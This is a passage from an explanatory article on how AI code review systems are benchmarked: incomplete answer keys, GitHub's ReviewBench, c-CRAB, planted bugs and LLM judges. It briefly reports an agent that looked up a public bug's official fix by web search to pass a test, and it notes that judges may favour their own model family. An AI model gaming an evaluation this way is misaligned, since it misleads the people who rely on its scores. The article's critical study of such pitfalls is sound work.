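In general, let M be the number of comments that match the list, V the number that are valid but unlisted and W the number that are wrong. Then

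measured precision = M / (M + V + W)

true precision = (M + V) / (M + V + W)

So if everything on the list is real and the judge makes no mistakes, measured precision can be too low but never too high. It would be easy to live with an error that lowered every score by the same amount. But this one falls on the reviewers that find the most unlisted issues, so it can reverse a ranking. Reviewer B posts five comments on the same pull request, three of which match the list and two of which are wrong:

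| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Match the list | 3 | 3 |
| Valid but unlisted | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong | 3 | 2 |
| Measured precision | 30% | 60% |
| True precision | 70% | 60% |
| Measured recall | 60% | 60% |

B appears to be twice as precise as A but is actually less precise.

An incomplete list also distorts recall. Both reviewers found three of the five listed issues, so they tie at 60%. But the pull request has at least nine real issues, of which A found seven and B found three. If there are exactly nine, true recall is 78% for A and 33% for B. If there are 20, it is 35% and 15%. Measured recall can therefore be too high or too low, and it is impossible to tell which from the list alone.

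The problem is also likely to grow as AI reviewers improve. If a system is no better than the people who wrote the list, most of its valid comments will probably match issues on the list. A better system will find more issues that they missed, and each one will lower its measured precision.

### GitHub's two sets of scores

GitHub, the website that hosts much of the world's open-source software, published its own benchmark in October 2026. Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026), in *ReviewBench*, introduced it as a test built on representative pull requests, with ground truth from several sources. (LangChain's benchmark has the same name but is unrelated.)

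GitHub's ReviewBench benchmark has 219 pull requests from 187 public projects in 19 programming languages, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test*. The mix of languages and project sizes follows that of GitHub as a whole, but GitHub included fewer tiny single-file changes because review matters more for larger changes.

To build its list of reference findings, which it calls the golden set, GitHub first gathered candidates from human reviewers, later changes to the code, analysis tools and AI models. It then merged candidates that described the same issue and assessed every remaining candidate against the same criteria. Each source should catch some issues that the others miss. For instance, a human reviewer may object to a design that no tool would flag, and a later change to the code may reveal a bug that every reviewer missed.

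GitHub nevertheless assumes that the golden set is incomplete, and reports two versions of precision, recall and F1. The grounded version uses only the golden set. For the augmented version, an AI judge also decides whether the comments that match nothing in the golden set are valid.

Reviewer A has a grounded precision of 30%. If the judge correctly accepts the four valid extras and rejects the three wrong comments, A's augmented precision is 70%, which is the true figure. If the judge also accepts one of the wrong comments, augmented precision rises to 80%. Augmented precision replaces grounded precision's consistent underestimate with an error that depends on the judge.

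GitHub compares systems mainly on grounded recall and uses the augmented scores to assess each system individually. Keeping the two apart is sensible because a reviewer could raise its augmented recall by adding trivial comments. Suppose that augmented recall counts each accepted extra both as an issue found and as an issue that was there to find. Reviewer A then scores 7/9, or 78%. If A adds another 16 trivial but valid comments, its score rises to 23/25, or 92%, although it still misses the same two issues from the golden set. Its grounded recall would not change, because that measure scores every reviewer against the same golden set.

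However, grounded recall does not penalise false alarms, so a reviewer can raise it by commenting on everything. Leaderboard users can guard against this by ranking systems on a weighted F1 score, similar to SIR-Bench's, with a β they choose. The golden set may also favour systems that resemble the AI models that contributed to it, as in AACR-Bench.

The leaderboard also has a smaller bias. GitHub runs each system three times on the full set, but after a system's first entry, GitHub publishes a new score only if it is higher than the old one. Since AI reviewers don't produce the same comments every time, a developer who resubmits an unchanged system often enough can expect its published score to rise gradually.

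Some results followed in December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026), GitHub tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with a budget of $3 per review. Together, the two models caught 66.2% of the critical bugs in ReviewBench, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model set-up.

Both figures are about twice the best detection rate in CR-Bench-v2, but that doesn't mean AI reviewers have become twice as good. GitHub's test used newer models, counted only critical bugs, and relied on a list that AI models had helped to compile. GitHub gives neither precision nor a margin of error for these figures, so it is unclear how many of the two models' comments were noise or whether the five-point gap would appear again if the test were repeated. GitHub uses the benchmark to choose which product changes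 to try out on users, and bases its final decision on those trials.

### Leaving precision out

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* avoids the problem by not reporting precision for its AI reviewers. The way it built its list of known issues shows why gaps are hard to prevent.

The paper tests whether an AI reviewer does better when it can read the record of how a coding agent (an AI system that writes software) produced a change, as well as the finished code. Three coding agents each attempted the same 113 programming tasks, producing 339 pieces of code to review. Each task had a reference solution that the agents and the reviewers never saw. A language model compared each attempt with the reference solution and listed the problems it found, 882 in total.

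A list like this has gaps because it contains only problems that show up as differences from one reference solution. Suppose a task had been to write the shop's payment function, and the reference solution checked whether the first payment had gone through before sending another. The comparison would reveal the double charge. But if the reference solution also called its function "handle", a reviewer's fair complaint about the name would match nothing on the list. The list can also contain items that aren't problems, since an agent may have chosen a different but equally good design.

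The paper therefore reports only recall, pooled over all the tasks:

R = (C₁ + C₂ + … + C₁₁₃) / (G₁ + G₂ + … + G₁₁₃)

where Gᵢ is the number of reference findings for task i and Cᵢ is the number of them that the reviewer found. Pooling gives every finding the same weight. If the paper had averaged the recall of each task instead, a finding in a task with only one would have counted ten times as much as a finding in a task with ten.

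In one set-up, the reviewer saw only the finished code, made 376 comments and found 99 of 355 reference findings, for a recall of 27.9%. Its precision is unknown, because nobody had checked whether the other 277 or so comments were wrong. Dividing 99 by 376 would give a precision of about 26%, but only by counting all of those comments as wrong.

If precision isn't measured, a rise in recall could simply mean that the reviewer made more comments. Counting the comments is a partial check. When the reviewer in the same set-up also had the agent's record, and first turned it into a list of questions to investigate, its recall rose to 36.3% with 394 comments. It found 30% more known issues with 5% more comments, so volume alone can't explain the improvement. The count doesn't show whether the other comments were any good.

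The paper reports a precision of 100% for the method of writing the list, not for the reviewers. To test the method, the paper had the language model compare the first and final versions of 100 pull requests that people had reviewed, without seeing the human comments. On average, the model recovered 81% of the points the human reviewers had raised, and everything it wrote matched one of those points.

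This is weaker support than it seems. Each of these pull requests had exactly two versions, one before the reviewers' comments and one after, so much of the difference between them was presumably what the reviewers had asked for. A coding agent's attempt and an independent reference solution can differ for many other reasons. The paper also acknowledges that some of its 882 findings may be wrong or duplicated.

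A small part of the list is backed by test results. Each programming task came with hidden tests, and 51 of the findings explain why an agent's code failed them. When the reviewer turned the agent's record into questions, average recall across all the set-ups rose from 22.9% to 40.4% on those findings and from 22.8% to 29.7% on the rest. A language model decided which findings explained which failures, but the failures came from running the code.

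## Turning review comments into tests and planting known bugs

Running a test gives a firmer answer than asking a judge whether two comments match. Some evaluators have therefore tried to create ground truth, either by turning a human reviewer's comment into a test or by planting a bug at a known location in the code.

### From a comment to a test

In March 2026, *Code Review Agent Benchmark* introduced c-CRAB, a benchmark that turns human review comments into tests. An AI reviewer comments on a pull request without seeing what the human reviewer wrote. A separate coding agent then revises the code using the AI's comments, and a test written from the human's comment runs on the result. If the test passes, c-CRAB counts the AI reviewer as having raised the human's concern.

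For the online shop's double charge, the test could simulate a payment service that takes six seconds to reply and check that the customer pays only once. The original code would fail this test, but if the AI reviewer warned about the second charge and the coding agent fixed it, the revised code would pass regardless of how the warning was worded.

The researchers began with 1,313 human comments on 671 pull requests and narrowed them down in four stages:

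1. They labelled 100 comments by hand and used them to refine the instructions for a language model, GPT-5.2. The model then removed comments that raised no specific, checkable issue, such as questions and praise.
2. They set up an isolated environment for each pull request, with the software it needs to run.
3. GPT-5.2 wrote a test for each comment, with up to three attempts. The test had to fail on the code the human had reviewed and pass on the code after its author had dealt with the comment.
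4. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, revised the code using the human comment without seeing the test. If it couldn't pass the test within a fixed number of attempts, the researchers dropped the comment.

| Stage | Pull requests left | Comments left | Comments lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 671 | 1,313 | |
| Filtering | 410 | 595 | 718 |
| Setting up environments | 410 | 595 | 0 |
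| Writing tests | 339 | 481 | 114 |
| Trial revision | 184 | 234 | 247 |

About 18% of the comments survived. Only 42 of the 234 resulting tests run the code under review and check what it does. The other 192 inspect the source code for particular text or structure, such as the name of a data type.

### What "about 40%" means

The researchers tested four AI reviewers. The counts below follow from their published percentages.

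| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Passed, tests that run the code (of 42) | Passed, tests that inspect the source (of 192) | Passed, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 16 | 59 | 75 (32.1%) |
| Devin | 7.3 | 13 | 45 | 58 (24.8%) |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 16 | 38 | 54 (23.1%) |
| Codex | 1.8 | 16 | 31 | 47 (20.1%) |

The 40% figure counts the 97 tests (41.5%) that passed with the help of at least one of the four reviewers. No single reviewer scored that high. To get the combined result, a team would have to run all four and deal with about 19 comments on each pull request.

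The paper also gives human reviewers a score of 100%. They could not have scored anything else, because the fourth stage of building the benchmark removed every comment that had not led to a passing revision.

A failed test doesn't mean the AI's comments were bad, either. Two of the researchers examined 92 comments from the four AI reviewers and judged 77 of them (84%) useful. c-CRAB gives no credit for a useful point that the human reviewer didn't make. Its score is a form of recall, measured against a selected set of human concerns, and c-CRAB doesn't measure precision.

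### When the revising agent decides the result

A pass depends on the coding agent as well as on the review. The fourth stage shows that the agent can resolve each concern when given the human's comment, but it doesn't show that the agent needs the comment to do so. The paper reports no run in which the agent revised the code without any review.

The agent could earn the reviewer an undeserved pass in at least three ways:

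- It may notice the problem by itself. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an agent took a second look at existing solutions to 500 programming tasks, with checking procedures but no reviewer's comments. Eight solutions that had failed their tests now passed, and two that had passed now failed.
- A mistaken comment may lead it to the right place. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, found that in 68% of missed security flaws, the AI reviewer had reported a problem in a file containing the flaw but had misdiagnosed it. A capable agent that opened the file might spot the real flaw.
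- It may look up the answer. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, describe a Claude Code agent that used web search to find the official fix for a public bug and then followed it. c-CRAB's pull requests are public too, so an agent with web access could do the same whatever the review contained.

The agent can also cause an undeserved failure. In one of c-CRAB's pull requests, the human reviewer objected to a 200-character limit on a database field and asked for the TextField type, which has no such limit. Claude Code's review noticed the same problem but suggested raising the limit to 400 or documenting it. The agent followed that advice, and the test failed because it looked for the word "TextField" in the source. The researchers regard this as a strength, since the suggested fix was worse than the human's. That is a fair point,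 but the score then depends on both finding the problem and proposing a particular solution.

Long reviews could also cause failures. In the trial revision, the agent worked from the human comment. A review by Devin or Claude Code gives it seven comments on average, and it may neglect the one that matters. The agent's work also varies from run to run, so it might fail at a revision it completed in the trial.

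Running the agent with an empty review, and reporting that score next to the others, would show how many tests it passes unaided. If it passed 5%, Codex's review would account for only about 15 percentage points of its 20% score. Adding a second coding agent from another company would also help, because Claude Code is both the revising agent and the highest-scoring reviewer. It may be better at acting on its own comments, although nobody has shown this.

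### What a narrow test misses

A c-CRAB test covers one concern, so a revision can pass it and still break something else. Le and colleagues, who work at Northwestern University, measured how much a narrow test can miss in a related task, the repair of security bugs. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects and asked AI agents to fix them. They then checked whether:

- the program still built
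- the input that used to trigger the bug still caused a failure in any of ten runs
- the project's existing tests still passed
- the tests that the maintainers had added with their own fix also passed

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed existing tests | Passed maintainers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

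Opus 4.7, the newest of the three, wrote patches that stopped the crash in 101 cases, but 33 of those patches failed the maintainers' tests. An evaluator who checked only for the crash would have counted all 33 as successes.

For example, PHP's range function, which lists the numbers between two endpoints, crashed when one endpoint was 9.9 and the other was an empty list. The maintainers corrected the faulty condition. Another possible patch rejects any pair of endpoints unless both are text. This also stops the crash and passes the existing tests, but it rejects the number 9.9 paired with the text "0", which PHP is supposed to accept. This patch fails only the new test that the maintainers wrote.

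Changing the test conditions can also raise the narrow score much more than the broader one. When Le and colleagues told Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test the projects containing the 25 C and C++ bugs, it stopped five more crashes but passed the maintainers' tests on only two more bugs.

The maintainers' tests can be incomplete or accept only one of several good fixes. They can also fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. In one case an agent fixed the bug correctly and updated a test in the same file as the maintainers' new test. The evaluation software couldn't merge the two versions and recorded a failure. Le and colleagues now restore such files before adding the maintainers' tests.

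These results concern patches rather than reviews, so they don't show how many of c-CRAB's passes are undeserved. But c-CRAB's tests are probably narrower than the maintainers' tests, because a language model wrote each one to capture a single comment. When two researchers examined 50 of them, they disagreed about some, including tests that covered only part of the comment and tests tied too closely to one implementation.

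### Which concerns survive

The three objections to the shop's pull request would fare differently if someone tried to turn them into tests:

- The double charge converts well, because a test can count the payments.
- The name "handle" converts badly. A test can check that the name has changed, but "process" would pass and be no clearer. If the test required "retry_payment", it would reject "resend_payment", which is just as good.
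- The threads convert only in part. A test can check that they are gone, but not whether the code is easier to follow. It would also fail an author who kept the threads and explained them to the reviewer's satisfaction.

c-CRAB therefore keeps some comments about design and readability, mainly those where a reviewer asked for a specific change that a program can recognise. It is more likely to drop questions. The question "Does the payment company ignore repeated requests?" could lead the author to discover the double charge, but it doesn't request a change that a test could check. *Code Review is a Conversation* (2026) argues more generally that benchmarks neglect the value of the discussion between reviewer and author.

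The trial revision also removes comments that the agent failed on, which were 247 of the 481 with a working test. Some of those tests may have been too strict, but other comments may have needed a larger change or knowledge of the project that the comment didn't supply. Sonnet 4.6 could act on the remaining comments, so they are likely to be clearer and easier to resolve than a typical concern.

Even among these, the AI reviewers did best on functional correctness and robustness to unusual input, and poorly on design and documentation. On maintainability, their pass rates ranged from 7.9% to 27.0%. They commented on these weaker areas less often than humans did, so part of the weakness is probably real. But a test that looks for one particular wording or structure is also harder to pass with a different fix, and the pass rates don't separate the two explanations.

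We can work out how little the score reveals about the discarded comments. Let t be the share of human concerns that become tests, S the reviewer's score on those tests, and U its unknown success rate on the rest. Its success rate on all the concerns is then

t × S + (1 − t) × U

For Claude Code, S is 0.32. If all 1,313 comments were real concerns, t would be 0.18 and the overall rate could be anywhere from 6% to 88%. Many of the discarded comments were only conversation, which a reviewer doesn't need to reproduce. If half of the discarded comments were conversation, t would be about 0.30 and the range would still be 10% to 79%.

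Other benchmarks select review comments more strictly. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 8,639 code review discussions. They used a language model to discard discussions about style, naming, tests or restructuring, and concerns that the reviewer had dropped or the author had declined. This left 865 bugs, or one discussion in ten. The best system they tested, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found in its first five comments.

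That is two and a half times Claude Code's score on c-CRAB, but the model is newer, the scoring method is different, and the test leaves out most of what reviewers discuss. Yang and colleagues say they meant to cover only the more objective part of review. Their result is good evidence that AI reviewers can find many of the bugs that humans find, but it doesn't show that they can do 80% of a reviewer's job.

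### Planting bugs

Planting a bug doesn't require a human review comment to start from. Planted bugs are called seeded defects, and there are two common ways to create them.

Injection by rule applies a fixed kind of edit to working code. A rule might change "less than" to "less than or equal to", or delete a check for missing data. Some tools use more elaborate rules. According to *RXSynth* (2026), DeepBugs inserts misused names, while SemSeed reuses patterns of edits found in real bug fixes. Rules are easy to apply and repeatable, but they often produce small, familiar mistakes.

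Injection by language model means asking a model to add a bug to the code. The model can make a larger change that fits the surrounding code, such as rewriting the shop's payment function to retry without checking whether the first payment succeeded. It can also reveal where the bug is. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) found that some bugs GPT-4 created for an earlier benchmark came with comments such as "Here is the bug".

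Either way, the evaluator can calculate recall on the planted bugs exactly. Precision is still unreliable, because the original code may have had bugs of its own that aren't on the list. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) acknowledges this possibility for the GitHub code in which it planted security flaws. Planting a questionable design choice, such as the threads, also wouldn't settle whether it is a defect.

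### Qodo's 580 issues

Qodo sells an AI code reviewer and has published a benchmark of 100 pull requests containing 580 known issues. According to Qodo's *How we built a real-world benchmark for AI code review*, the company first derived a set of coding rules for each project from its documentation and code. It chose pull requests that had needed no immediate follow-up fix and checked that they obeyed the rules. A language model then edited each one to break some of the rules without changing what the program did. Next, Qodo injected one to three bugs into each pull request, such as logical errors or mishandled failures. In a final check, it added any problems it found that had not been planted to the list of known issues.

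Each of the 100 pull requests contains at most three injected bugs, so these account for at most 300 of the 580 issues. The other 280 or more must be rule violations or problems found in the final check. Qodo gave every reviewer the written rules, so a large part of the benchmark tests whether a reviewer can apply instructions it has been given. That skill is useful, and written rules make some questions of code quality testable, but only by settling in advance what counts as good code.

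An LLM judge matches comments to the list, and a comment counts as a hit only if it also points to the right place in the code. Qodo reports an F1 of 60.1% for its own product, ahead of seven competitors.

Jai (2026), in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, objects that a language model invented the bugs in Qodo's benchmark and that nobody has shown they resemble real ones in type or subtlety. Jai adds that outsiders can't check the scores because Qodo hasn't published the list of injected bugs, although it describes the benchmark as public. The article comes from DeepSource, a competitor with its own benchmark, and Jai discloses this conflict of interest.

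The self-interest objection applies to the whole industry. Jai found that, as of February 2026, every vendor with a published benchmark had come first in its own. One of them, Greptile, reported that its product found 82% of the bugs in 50 pull requests from five projects. When a competitor, Augment Code, ran its own evaluation on pull requests from the same five projects, Greptile's product scored 45%. The gap shows how much a score can depend on the vendor's choices. It doesn't prove that Greptile cheated, because Augment had expanded and corrected the dataset and also had a reason to prefer a lower figure.

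### Are planted bugs easier to find?

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, found the largest reported gap between models' scores on planted and natural bugs. They used rules to plant 100 bugs in short pieces of code and collected 50 real pull requests that had fixed bugs. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of five models, had an F1 of 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real pull requests.

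Factors other than planting may explain most of that gap. The median change was 5 lines long for the planted bugs and 117 for the real ones. The answer key for the real pull requests also counted every passage the fix removed or changed as the location of a bug, although some of those edits may have been tidying up. On a separate set of 50 real pull requests, where people had chosen the reference comments, the same model had an F1 of 0.364. Kumar and colleagues did the work as part of a project at VibeOps, which sells a code review product.

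*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) provides a fairer comparison using hardware designs, which engineers also write as code. Twelve models reviewed the same 42 designs, once with a bug planted by rule and once with a natural bug, meaning a mistake a language model had made when trying to write the design. The models missed the planted bug in 9 of 504 reviews (1.8%) and the natural one in 28 of 504 (5.6%). The planted bugs were easier to find, but the difference was much smaller than Kumar and colleagues' figures suggest. The natural bugs all came from language models, and human mistakes may differ.

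How realistic a planted bug looks is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. *SWE-Synth* (2025) asked 11 people with Python experience to tell its artificial bugs from real ones, and they were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. But they could see the fix and the error log, whereas a code reviewer has to notice that something is wrong.

Planted bugs can also be harder to find than natural ones. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors had to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The resulting bugs were harder for people to find, and more severe on average, than a set of natural bugs from ChatGPT's code. But the natural set contained only bugs that somebody had already caught.

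## Human experts and AI judges as the standard

No test can show whether using threads in an online shop's payment function is worth the added complexity, so evaluators have to rely on opinion to score a code review comment about it. They ask experienced developers to rate such comments, or they have a language model do it at a fraction of the cost. The scores are only as good as the raters, so evaluators also need to measure how good the raters are.

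### How people rate review comments

Suppose three developers will rate the comments that several AI reviewers made on the shop's pull request. A careful evaluator first removes the AI reviewers' names, so that developers don't mark a comment up because it came from a product they like. This is called blinded rating. It is rarely perfect, because systems differ in the length and layout of their comments, and a developer who has used one may recognise it.

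The evaluator then gives the developers a rubric, which is a written definition of each label. Without a rubric, one developer might call the complaint about the name "handle" valid because it is correct, while another calls it invalid because they would never hold up a change over a name. The evaluator can state in the rubric whether correct but trivial comments count as valid.

Finally, the evaluator combines the ratings, usually by taking the label most of the developers chose. A two-to-one vote then looks the same as a unanimous one, so the evaluator should also report how often the developers agreed.

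### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that two raters label identically. It flatters raters who use one label most of the time. In this invented example, two developers label 100 comments:

| | Second rater: valid | Second rater: invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: valid | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| First rater: invalid | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

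They agree on 70% of the comments, and each calls 70% of them valid. But two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters improve on that:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here κ = (0.70 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.29. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

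One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common each label is. The same 70% agreement would give a kappa of 0.40 if both raters had called half of the comments valid, but 0.06 if both had called 80% valid. A low kappa can therefore mean that the raters can't tell good comments from bad ones, or that the sample had few bad ones.

Percentage agreement and kappa can give quite different impressions of real data. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports both for several collections of human labels. People who answered yes/no questions about climate articles agreed 79% of the time, and people who assessed the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers agreed 69% of the time. The kappas (in a version for more than two raters) were 0.57 and 0.53, so most of the ten-point difference disappears after correcting for chance.

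### Three developers and sixty comments

Pereira and colleagues had two software engineers and a technical director from their own company label 60 of GPT-5.2's review comments as bug hits, valid suggestions or noise. Agreement between pairs of these experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75.

Readers could easily mistake these raw agreement figures for kappas, which would be lower. If the experts used the three labels equally often, a third of their labels would match by chance, and the kappas would range from roughly 0.2 to 0.6. The published percentages also imply that all three experts agreed on only 29 of the 60 comments.

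Rating review comments is hard because the right label can depend on facts about the project. One comment warned that a change to Django used syntax that would crash on versions of Python older than 2.7, and the expert label was "noise". The warning is true of Python, but whether it matters depends on which versions Django still supported at the time, and a rater has to know that or look it up.

*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher kappa of 0.87. Its benchmark, MCR-Bench, has 2,269 tasks from pull requests that went through at least two rounds of comments and revisions. A language model listed the defects that human reviewers had raised and tracked whether later revisions resolved them. Two developers then checked each task independently, and a third joined them to settle disagreements.

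About 65% of the defects in MCR-Bench concern documentation, code structure, tests and other aspects of maintainability, so an easy subject doesn't explain the high agreement. But the developers only had to check what a reviewer had objected to and whether the code had changed in response, both of which are in the project's records. That is easier than deciding whether the reviewer was right. They were also checking an existing answer, on tasks where the language model had given the same answer three times.

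### Two committees for the same paper

Few code review studies send the same change to a second group of experts. But when maintainers reassessed patches that their projects had already merged, they approved only 68% of them. The best-known experiments with a second group of reviewers come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that selects papers by expert review.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), written by the organisers of the 2014 conference, explains how the first one worked. The organisers divided their reviewers into two groups at random and sent about 170 of the 1,678 submissions to both. Within each group, a paper had at least three reviewers and a senior member who oversaw them, and neither group saw the other's reviews. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) gives the results of that experiment and of a larger one in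 2021:

| | Papers with two decisions | Accepted by only one committee |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 166 | 43 (25.9%) |
| 2021 | 882 | 203 (23.0%) |

The disagreement rate was as low as 23% mainly because both committees rejected most of the papers. *The Review Lottery* (2026) counts 401 acceptances by the two 2021 committees combined. Since 203 papers got in with only one committee, both committees must have accepted 99. A paper that one committee accepted therefore had about an even chance of being rejected by the other.

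Two committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers at random would have disagreed on 35% of them. The kappa for 2021 is therefore about 0.34. The original count treats 118 withdrawn papers as agreements, and excluding them lowers the kappa to 0.31.

The disagreement rate drops to 16.0% if borderline verdicts on either side count as agreement. But the committees agreed no better about the best papers. One picked 29 papers for the more prominent presentations and the other picked 25, with only three in common.

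The two committees also gave different reasons. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) found that when a reviewer on one committee made a claim, the other committee made exactly the same claim about one time in eight, and raised the point at some level of detail about one time in three. The study also checked claims against the reviewed papers. Among the claims that a paper's text could clearly settle, it found evidence against about a third. That figure may overstate how many claims were wrong, because researchers could fix a problem in an accepted paper before publication, which would make a correct criticism look mistaken.

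Individual reviewers are even less consistent. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the disagreement arose because different people had reviewed the two papers, so a harsh reviewer could reverse the order.

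The experiments show that a panel of experts, working carefully with a written form, can still disagree with an equally qualified panel. The percentages don't apply to code review, because papers compete for a limited number of places, while a project can merge every good pull request.

### What an LLM judge receives

Human rating is also slow. In Pereira and colleagues' study, experts labelled only 60 of GPT-5.2's roughly 1,600 comments, and an LLM judge labelled the rest.

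An LLM judge receives a prompt containing the code review comment, any reference material the evaluator supplies and a description of the possible labels. It returns a label or a score, often with a short reason. Judges are commonly used either to rate a comment for qualities such as usefulness, relevance and clarity (pointwise scoring) or to decide whether it identifies a known defect (matching).

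Zheng and colleagues compared both designs with human labels. Four senior developers examined a tenth of the comments that language models had written on MCR-Bench, and recorded how many of the known defects the comments had found. Zheng and colleagues then measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for ordered scores in which a large disagreement costs more than a small one:

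κ_w = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of cases with a human score of i and an automatic score of j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance.

| Automatic method | Agreement with developers |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (shared words) | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 (shared words) | 0.27 |
| Pointwise scoring, three judges | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| Matching to a known defect, three judges | 0.67 to 0.73 |

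This is further evidence against word overlap. The comparison between the two kinds of judge is less fair, because the developers had answered the same question as the matching judges. If a comment makes an excellent point that isn't on the list, a pointwise judge should score it highly, but that score would count as an error in this table. Matching is therefore the better way to measure detection, but the result doesn't show which design is better at recognising a useful comment.

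Pereira and colleagues' judges identify bug hits and separate valid suggestions from noise at the same time. The published prompt includes a description of the bug, the names of the files that the fix changed, and the comment with its location, but not the code under review.

That is enough to tell whether two descriptions refer to the same bug, but much less suitable for deciding whether some other comment is correct, because the judge can only assess whether it sounds plausible. The warning about old versions of Python, for example, sounds reasonable. The experts had more information, since the published example of their work includes a link to the pull request and the full text of the fix.

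### The same comments, scored by three judges

Pereira and colleagues gave the same comments to three judges from different companies. Their usefulness rates for five systems (in the self-revising version, where there was one) were:

| System that wrote the comments | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.4% | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 98.1% | 77.7% | 58.1% |
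| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 78.5% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.0% | 75.2% | 38.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 86.8% | 63.0% | 33.7% |

The judges ranked the systems in almost the same order, differing only on second and third place. However, GPT-5-mini's comments were either nearly all worth reading or mostly noise, depending on the judge. A team could use these figures to choose between two systems, but not to decide whether either is good enough to install.

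The wording of the prompt matters as much as the choice of judge. Pereira and colleagues also tried a strict and a lenient prompt on GPT-5.2's comments, with these usefulness rates for the self-revised reviews:

| Judge | Balanced prompt | Strict prompt | Lenient prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 53.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.5% | 50.7% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.4% | 51.0% | 43.8% |

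Oddly, the lenient prompt produced much lower scores than the balanced one. This is probably because it included a general instruction to be generous but left out the balanced prompt's instruction to reserve "noise" for annoying or unhelpful comments.

Detection rates varied only from 29.3% to 34.5% across the same nine combinations. Comparisons between versions were also stable, with GPT-5.2's revised reviews beating its first drafts on both measures for every judge and every prompt.

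### Favouritism and other biases

An AI judge may also favour some systems over others. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues in which judges gave higher scores to answers from their own model family. It also cites evidence that a judge comparing two answers can change its choice when their order is swapped. Evaluators can address this order effect by running each comparison in both orders.

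The figures above allow a rough check of whether GPT-5.4 prefers systems from its own family. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS come from OpenAI, while Gemma and Gemini Code Assist come from Google. GPT-5.4's usefulness rates exceed Claude's by 10, 19 and 24 percentage points for the OpenAI models and by 17 and 20 for the Google systems, so it seems to be generous to both groups. But its scores are so close to 100% that a preference for its own family would be hard to detect.

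Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the answer key's descriptions of the known bugs, so a Claude judge might also favour comments with similar phrasing. If it did, the effect was small, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported the lowest detection rate of the three judges for eight of the nine systems tested.

An AI judge may also be biased toward longer comments. A comment that lists six possible problems sounds thorough, and it has six chances to resemble the known bug. Evaluators can check for this bias by comparing the judge's labels with human labels separately for short and long comments.

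Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *APRES* (2026) had committees of language models review scientific papers and found that they disagreed with each other less often than the NeurIPS committees had. Disagreement was especially low between models of the same family. This shows that the models are consistent, but models with the same training may also make the same mistakes.

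LLM judges can also be too harsh. Katzy and colleagues had people label 12,500 notes, in five human languages, that language models had written to explain pieces of code. LLM judges came closer to the human labels than any other automatic method, but they tended to be too critical and still missed many errors of meaning. These notes describe code instead of criticising it, and most weren't in English, so judges may do better on ordinary review comments.

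### Can a judge stand in for an expert?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same label as the majority of Pereira and colleagues' experts on 43 of the 60 comments (71.7%). This result is hard to judge because individual experts didn't always agree with the majority either.

Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test for this situation. It asks whether the judge represents a panel of experts about as well as one of the panel's own members does:

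1. Set aside one expert, A.
2. For each comment, work out the share of the remaining experts who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with A.
3. Give the judge a point if its share is at least as high as A's, and give A a point if A's share is at least as high as the judge's. In a tie, both get a point.
4. Average the points over all the comments. Call the results ρ(judge) and ρ(A).
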